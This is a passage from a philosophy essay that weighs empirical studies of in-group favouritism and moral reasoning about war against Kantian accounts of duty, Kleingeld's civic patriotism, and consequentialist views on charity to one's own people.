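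In *War as a moral imperative (not just practical politics by other means)*, Ginges and Atran studied a more dangerous kind of loyalty, asking whether people decide about war by calculating its results or by following moral rules. They first surveyed 656 Jewish settlers in the West Bank about what they would do if a peace agreement required dismantling their settlement. How righteous settlers considered political violence accounted for about 12% of the variation in their willingness to take part in it, whereas how effective they considered it accounted for less than 0.01%. Perceived effectiveness mattered somewhat more for illegal but non-violent protest, such as blocking roads, where it accounted for about 3%.

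In three experiments, participants imagined that a brutal "Country X" had taken 100 of their fellow citizens hostage. Some participants considered using military force and others considered diplomacy. Most approved of their option if it would succeed completely. The experimenters then asked those who approved for the smallest success that would keep their support.

| Participants | What counted as success | Median answer, military force | Median answer, diplomacy |
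|---|---|---|---|
| 50 students at an American college | Hostages saved, out of 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 67 Americans online | Future attacks deterred, out of 100 | 1 | 60 |
| 30 people in Lagos, Nigeria | Hostages saved, out of 100 | 1 | 80 |

Another experiment, with 720 Palestinians, produced a smaller difference. When the number of Palestinian hostages saved fell from 100 to 10, support fell by 0.72 for diplomacy and by 0.56 for force, on a scale from 0 to 1. So these participants cared a good deal about results for both diplomacy and force.

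In the last experiment, 385 American students chose between a military plan and a diplomatic plan to save 600 hostages. One plan had a guaranteed result and the other was a gamble. People usually prefer to gamble when outcomes are described as deaths, and prefer certainty when they are described as lives saved. This pattern reversed when it conflicted with the plan participants seemed to prefer on moral grounds.

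Ginges and Atran conclude that people reason deontologically about war. Their experiments suggest that moral attitudes affect how much people care about results, but the evidence can be interpreted in other ways. Someone who would support a rescue that saved only one hostage may simply think that saving one person is a better result than saving nobody. Ginges and Atran also regard the demand that diplomacy save all 100 hostages as deontological, so they treat both ignoring the numbers and insisting on them as signs of the same way of thinking. More importantly for the question of favouritism, the hostages were always the participants' own people, never foreigners, so the experiments can't show that thinking in terms of duty makes people favour their own.

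### Favouritism among people who maximize

Roets, Bostyn and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, did compare groups. They used "minimal" groups, which experimenters form on the basis of something trivial, so that the members have no history together. In the first study, 425 students said which of two paintings they preferred, one by Klee and one by Kandinsky. They then divided points between a student who shared their taste and one who did not. More points meant that the recipient would have an easier and shorter task to do later. A typical set of options was:

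- 4 points for each student, which is equal.
- 6 points for one student and 4 for the other, which gives the largest total.
- 7 points for the student from the participant's own group and 2 for the other, which openly favours the group.

Participants chose the equal option most often, 75% of the time in one sample and 71% in the other. They chose the option with the largest total 16% and 20% of the time, and the openly partial option 9% and 8% of the time.

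To test for impartiality, the researchers varied which student got more from the option with the largest total. Participants chose that option 19% and 27% of the time when it gave more to the student from their own group, but only 13% and 14% of the time when it gave more to the other student. In the example above, rejecting it denied the outsider 2 points, even though the member of their own group would get 4 points either way.

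In a second study with 521 new students, the researchers made the equal option worse for everyone, for instance by offering only 2 points each. Participants chose the largest total much more often than before, but they still chose it more often when it favoured their own group (46% against 37% in one sample, and 48% against 32% in the other). Roets and colleagues write that participants chose the largest total almost twice as often when it favoured their own group. Judging by their averages, it was closer to one and a half times, but the difference went in the same direction in all four samples.

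These results make it hard to associate favouritism with duty and impartiality with maximizing. The most common choice in the first study was an equal division, which reduces the total benefit and favours nobody. Roets and colleagues suspect that many of those who maximized for their own group used the larger total as a more defensible way to favour it. But people who insist on equal shares aren't necessarily Kantians, since giving two students 2 points each when they could have had 6 and 4 fits poorly with making their happiness one's end.

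Participants also completed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, but the researchers report that differences in scores on this and two other questionnaires had very limited effects compared with the experimental conditions. If accepting utilitarian ideas protected well against favouritism, one might have expected scores on the scale to have a larger effect.

### Whether this is what Kant meant by duty

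Baron and colleagues measured what people felt they had a duty to do. Ginges and Atran call reasoning deontological if people follow moral rules regardless of the results, or out of all proportion to them, and they also count choosing something because it suits one's social identity. By this definition, a gangster who avenges his brother regardless of the consequences is reasoning deontologically. Kant would ask whether the gangster's maxim could be a law for everyone, including the man he intends to kill.

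For Kant, an act is a duty only if a law that holds for all rational beings requires it, however strongly someone feels obliged to do it. A Kantian considering a war would also have to consider how it would affect innocent people in Country X, whom nobody may treat merely as means. Ginges and Atran's question mentioned only the lives of the participants' own people.

The voter's maxim is roughly "I will support policies that benefit my country, even when they cost foreigners more, in order to repay what I owe it." If voters everywhere acted on this maxim, her country would suffer from everyone else's policies, and countries in similar positions would generally all lose, since each policy would cost other countries more than it gained at home. Her country might also be the one without vaccine next time. She could reply that it will always be rich enough to buy its vaccine first, but Herman's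 answer to Sidgwick's strong man would then apply to her, because no country is so secure that its citizens can rationally stake their lives on never needing foreign help.

This doesn't entirely clear Kant. If teaching people to revere duty made them more loyal to their nation and less concerned about strangers, that would be a real harm, even if they had misunderstood him. Kant's own opinions on race show that someone can state an impartial principle and apply it badly. But none of these studies compares people who learned Kant's idea of duty with people who learned another. They give good evidence that many people experience loyalty to their nation as a duty, but very little evidence that believing in duty produces that loyalty.

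### "Only my own people" and "my own people first"

Someone who favours their group might be acting on either of two maxims. The first is "I help only my own people." Like the rule of helping only one's own nation, it fails the universal-law test because a disaster could leave everyone in the group needing outside help. A nationalist whose group is so large and prosperous that he never expects to need outsiders might avoid this objection, but his maxim would still violate the Formula of Humanity because it gives outsiders' ends no weight.

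The other maxim is "I help my own people first, and others too." Everyone could act on it, and it doesn't treat anybody's ends as irrelevant. But much depends on what "first" means. If the man intends to help others only when nobody in his own group needs anything, he will never help them, because somebody in his group always needs something. His maxim then hardly differs from helping only his own people. If he intends to give his own people a larger share and always leave something for others, he really has adopted both ends.

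A rule that puts compatriots first, even if it also requires helping others, has the same form as "my own race first, and others too." Small children depend on particular adults, which gives the lawmakers in Kant's kingdom of ends a reason to accept a rule that puts families first. A Kantian who wants to put compatriots first needs a comparable reason.

### Kant's patriot and the whole world

In lectures on ethics from 1793–94, which survive in a student's notes (27:673–674), Kant says that a citizen of the world must be loyal to his country and also inclined to promote the good of the whole world. He objects to people who love only their own group, but also to a love of humanity so general that it loses its attachment to any particular person. This view is much closer to "my own people first, and others too" than to the exclusive maxim. But Kant describes a good attitude here without arguing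 for it, and he doesn't settle what the patriot should do when his country and the world need the same vaccine.

In *Kantian Patriotism*, Kleingeld (2000) describes Marcia Baron's argument that patriotic partiality is justified as far as similar partiality would be permissible for anyone in similar circumstances. A parent can likewise defend looking after her daughter by saying that anyone may look after their own child. Kleingeld thinks this argument is incomplete, because someone who believes that a kind of partiality is fine for everybody may only be generalizing their own preferences. She is right, since a man who favours his race can sincerely say that everyone else may favour theirs.

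Kleingeld tries to supply the missing reason. She distinguishes love of one's state as a community of free and equal citizens, which she calls civic patriotism, from loyalty to a nation with a common culture or ancestry. Her argument that citizens have a duty of civic patriotism runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a right to freedom, which only a just state can secure.
2. Everyone therefore has a duty to promote just states.
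3. A just state is a democracy, and a democracy needs the participation of its own citizens.
4. If all citizens promoted justice in general but ignored their own states, no democracy could function.
5. Citizens of a just state therefore have a duty not to neglect it entirely, and to show it some special concern.

The argument responds to John Simmons's objection that a duty to promote justice would require us to support every just state and gives us no reason to favour our own. The owner of a good bakery may want to serve everyone in the neighbourhood, but that doesn't oblige the residents to buy its bread. Kleingeld replies that a democracy differs from a bakery because its citizens are part of it. A Norwegian can give money to train judges in Ghana, but cannot take part in governing Ghana as a citizen. Kleingeld admits that many democracies work quite well even though some of their citizens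 take no interest, but she argues that one cannot consistently will that there be democracies and also that all citizens ignore their own.

Kleingeld's argument gives Kantians a reason to distinguish a state from a race, since nobody's freedom depends on a race's institutions. The duty of patriotism it supports applies only to citizens of just states, who owe it to the state as an institution of justice. The duty doesn't imply that compatriots come first, and it extends to how foreign residents are treated, because an injustice to them is also a failure of the state. Kleingeld says that the argument has very little to do with beneficence. It would require the voter to take part in governing her country and to want it to treat other countries justly, but it would not require her to keep the vaccine.

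Kleingeld finds no similar duty to a nation in the cultural sense. Some people need a national identity to live well, but others get their identity from their work or from a mixture of cultures. People also cannot generally claim that they do the most good by helping members of their own nation, since $100 from an American often feeds far more people in a poor country than in the United States. And if someone helped members of her own nation because it did the most good, she would be acting from beneficence rather than patriotism.

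Kleingeld does allow national feeling a small role. She imagines a state in which two minority nations are in danger of losing the right to vote. A member of one of them wants to work for justice and could do equally well for either nation, but cannot work for both. Helping either would be equally good, and this person may choose their own nation out of attachment to it. The choice still has moral worth because the underlying maxim is to help people in need.

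### When latitude favours one side every time

Kant's critics can still point to the latitude that the duty of beneficence leaves people. Suppose a wealthy man gives away £20,000 a year for thirty years, and every gift goes to his own religious community. He has never decided to exclude anyone else. Each year he reads an appeal from outside, finds one from his own community that he prefers, and tells himself he will help the others another time. Since an imperfect duty doesn't require any particular gift, he can claim he has never violated his duty.

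Kleingeld answers that latitude does not permit a policy of helping only one's own people. She follows Onora O'Neill and Barbara Herman in treating imperfect duties as constraints that apply together, so a person must serve their community in ways compatible with a commitment to the well-being of human beings in general. The man can't plausibly claim this commitment, since someone who had it would have acted on it at least once in thirty years. Kant's tests apply to the maxim a person really acts on, and the man's behaviour is good evidence that his maxim is to help only his own people.

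That answer works against a man who gives nothing to outsiders, but less clearly against a neighbour who sends them £200 of his £20,000 every year. The neighbour may have adopted outsiders' happiness as an end while giving his own community a very strong priority, or he may be giving a small sum to ease his conscience. He might not know which, and Kant admitted in the *Groundwork* (4:407) that people can never be certain of their own motives. Students in Roets and colleagues' study favoured people merely for liking the same painting, so a donor with this much discretion probably wouldn't always use it fairly.

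Kleingeld argues that civic patriotism is not unjust to foreigners as long as citizens allow them the same special concern for their own states. If we extended this reasoning to charity, it would be fair enough between equally rich countries. But if everyone gave to their own people first, poor people in rich countries would receive a lot and poor people in poor countries would receive very little. This was one of the objections to putting one's own race first, and it counts just as much against putting one's own nation first.

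Kleingeld's other requirements would help somewhat. States must treat each other justly, and individuals may not benefit their own country through trade practices that exploit poorer ones. But some poverty is not caused by injustice, and it would remain. A Kantian could add that the urgency of other people's needs limits the priority one may give to one's own group, so the neighbour should not pay for a new church organ while people outside his community are starving. This seems right, and the lawmakers in the kingdom of ends would have good reason to agree to it. But it settles only the easy cases. If the neighbour's community needs a hospice and a distant town needs a clinic, Kant's principles require him to take both needs seriously but do not determine how he should divide the money.

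A consequentialist can give the neighbour a more definite instruction, to send each pound wherever it will do the most good. But consequentialists can also defend helping one's own people. William Paley argued in 1785 that the world goes better if each person looks after his own concerns and family, because he would manage his neighbour's affairs with less knowledge and success. McMahan replies that affluent people today are an exception. They know that the very poor need food and medicine, and they can often provide these through organizations such as Oxfam better than the families or compatriots of the poor can.

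If McMahan is right, Paley's argument doesn't justify the neighbour's £200. The argument would be stronger if foreign charities wasted most of what they received, but someone who already wants to give at home may be quick to believe that they do.
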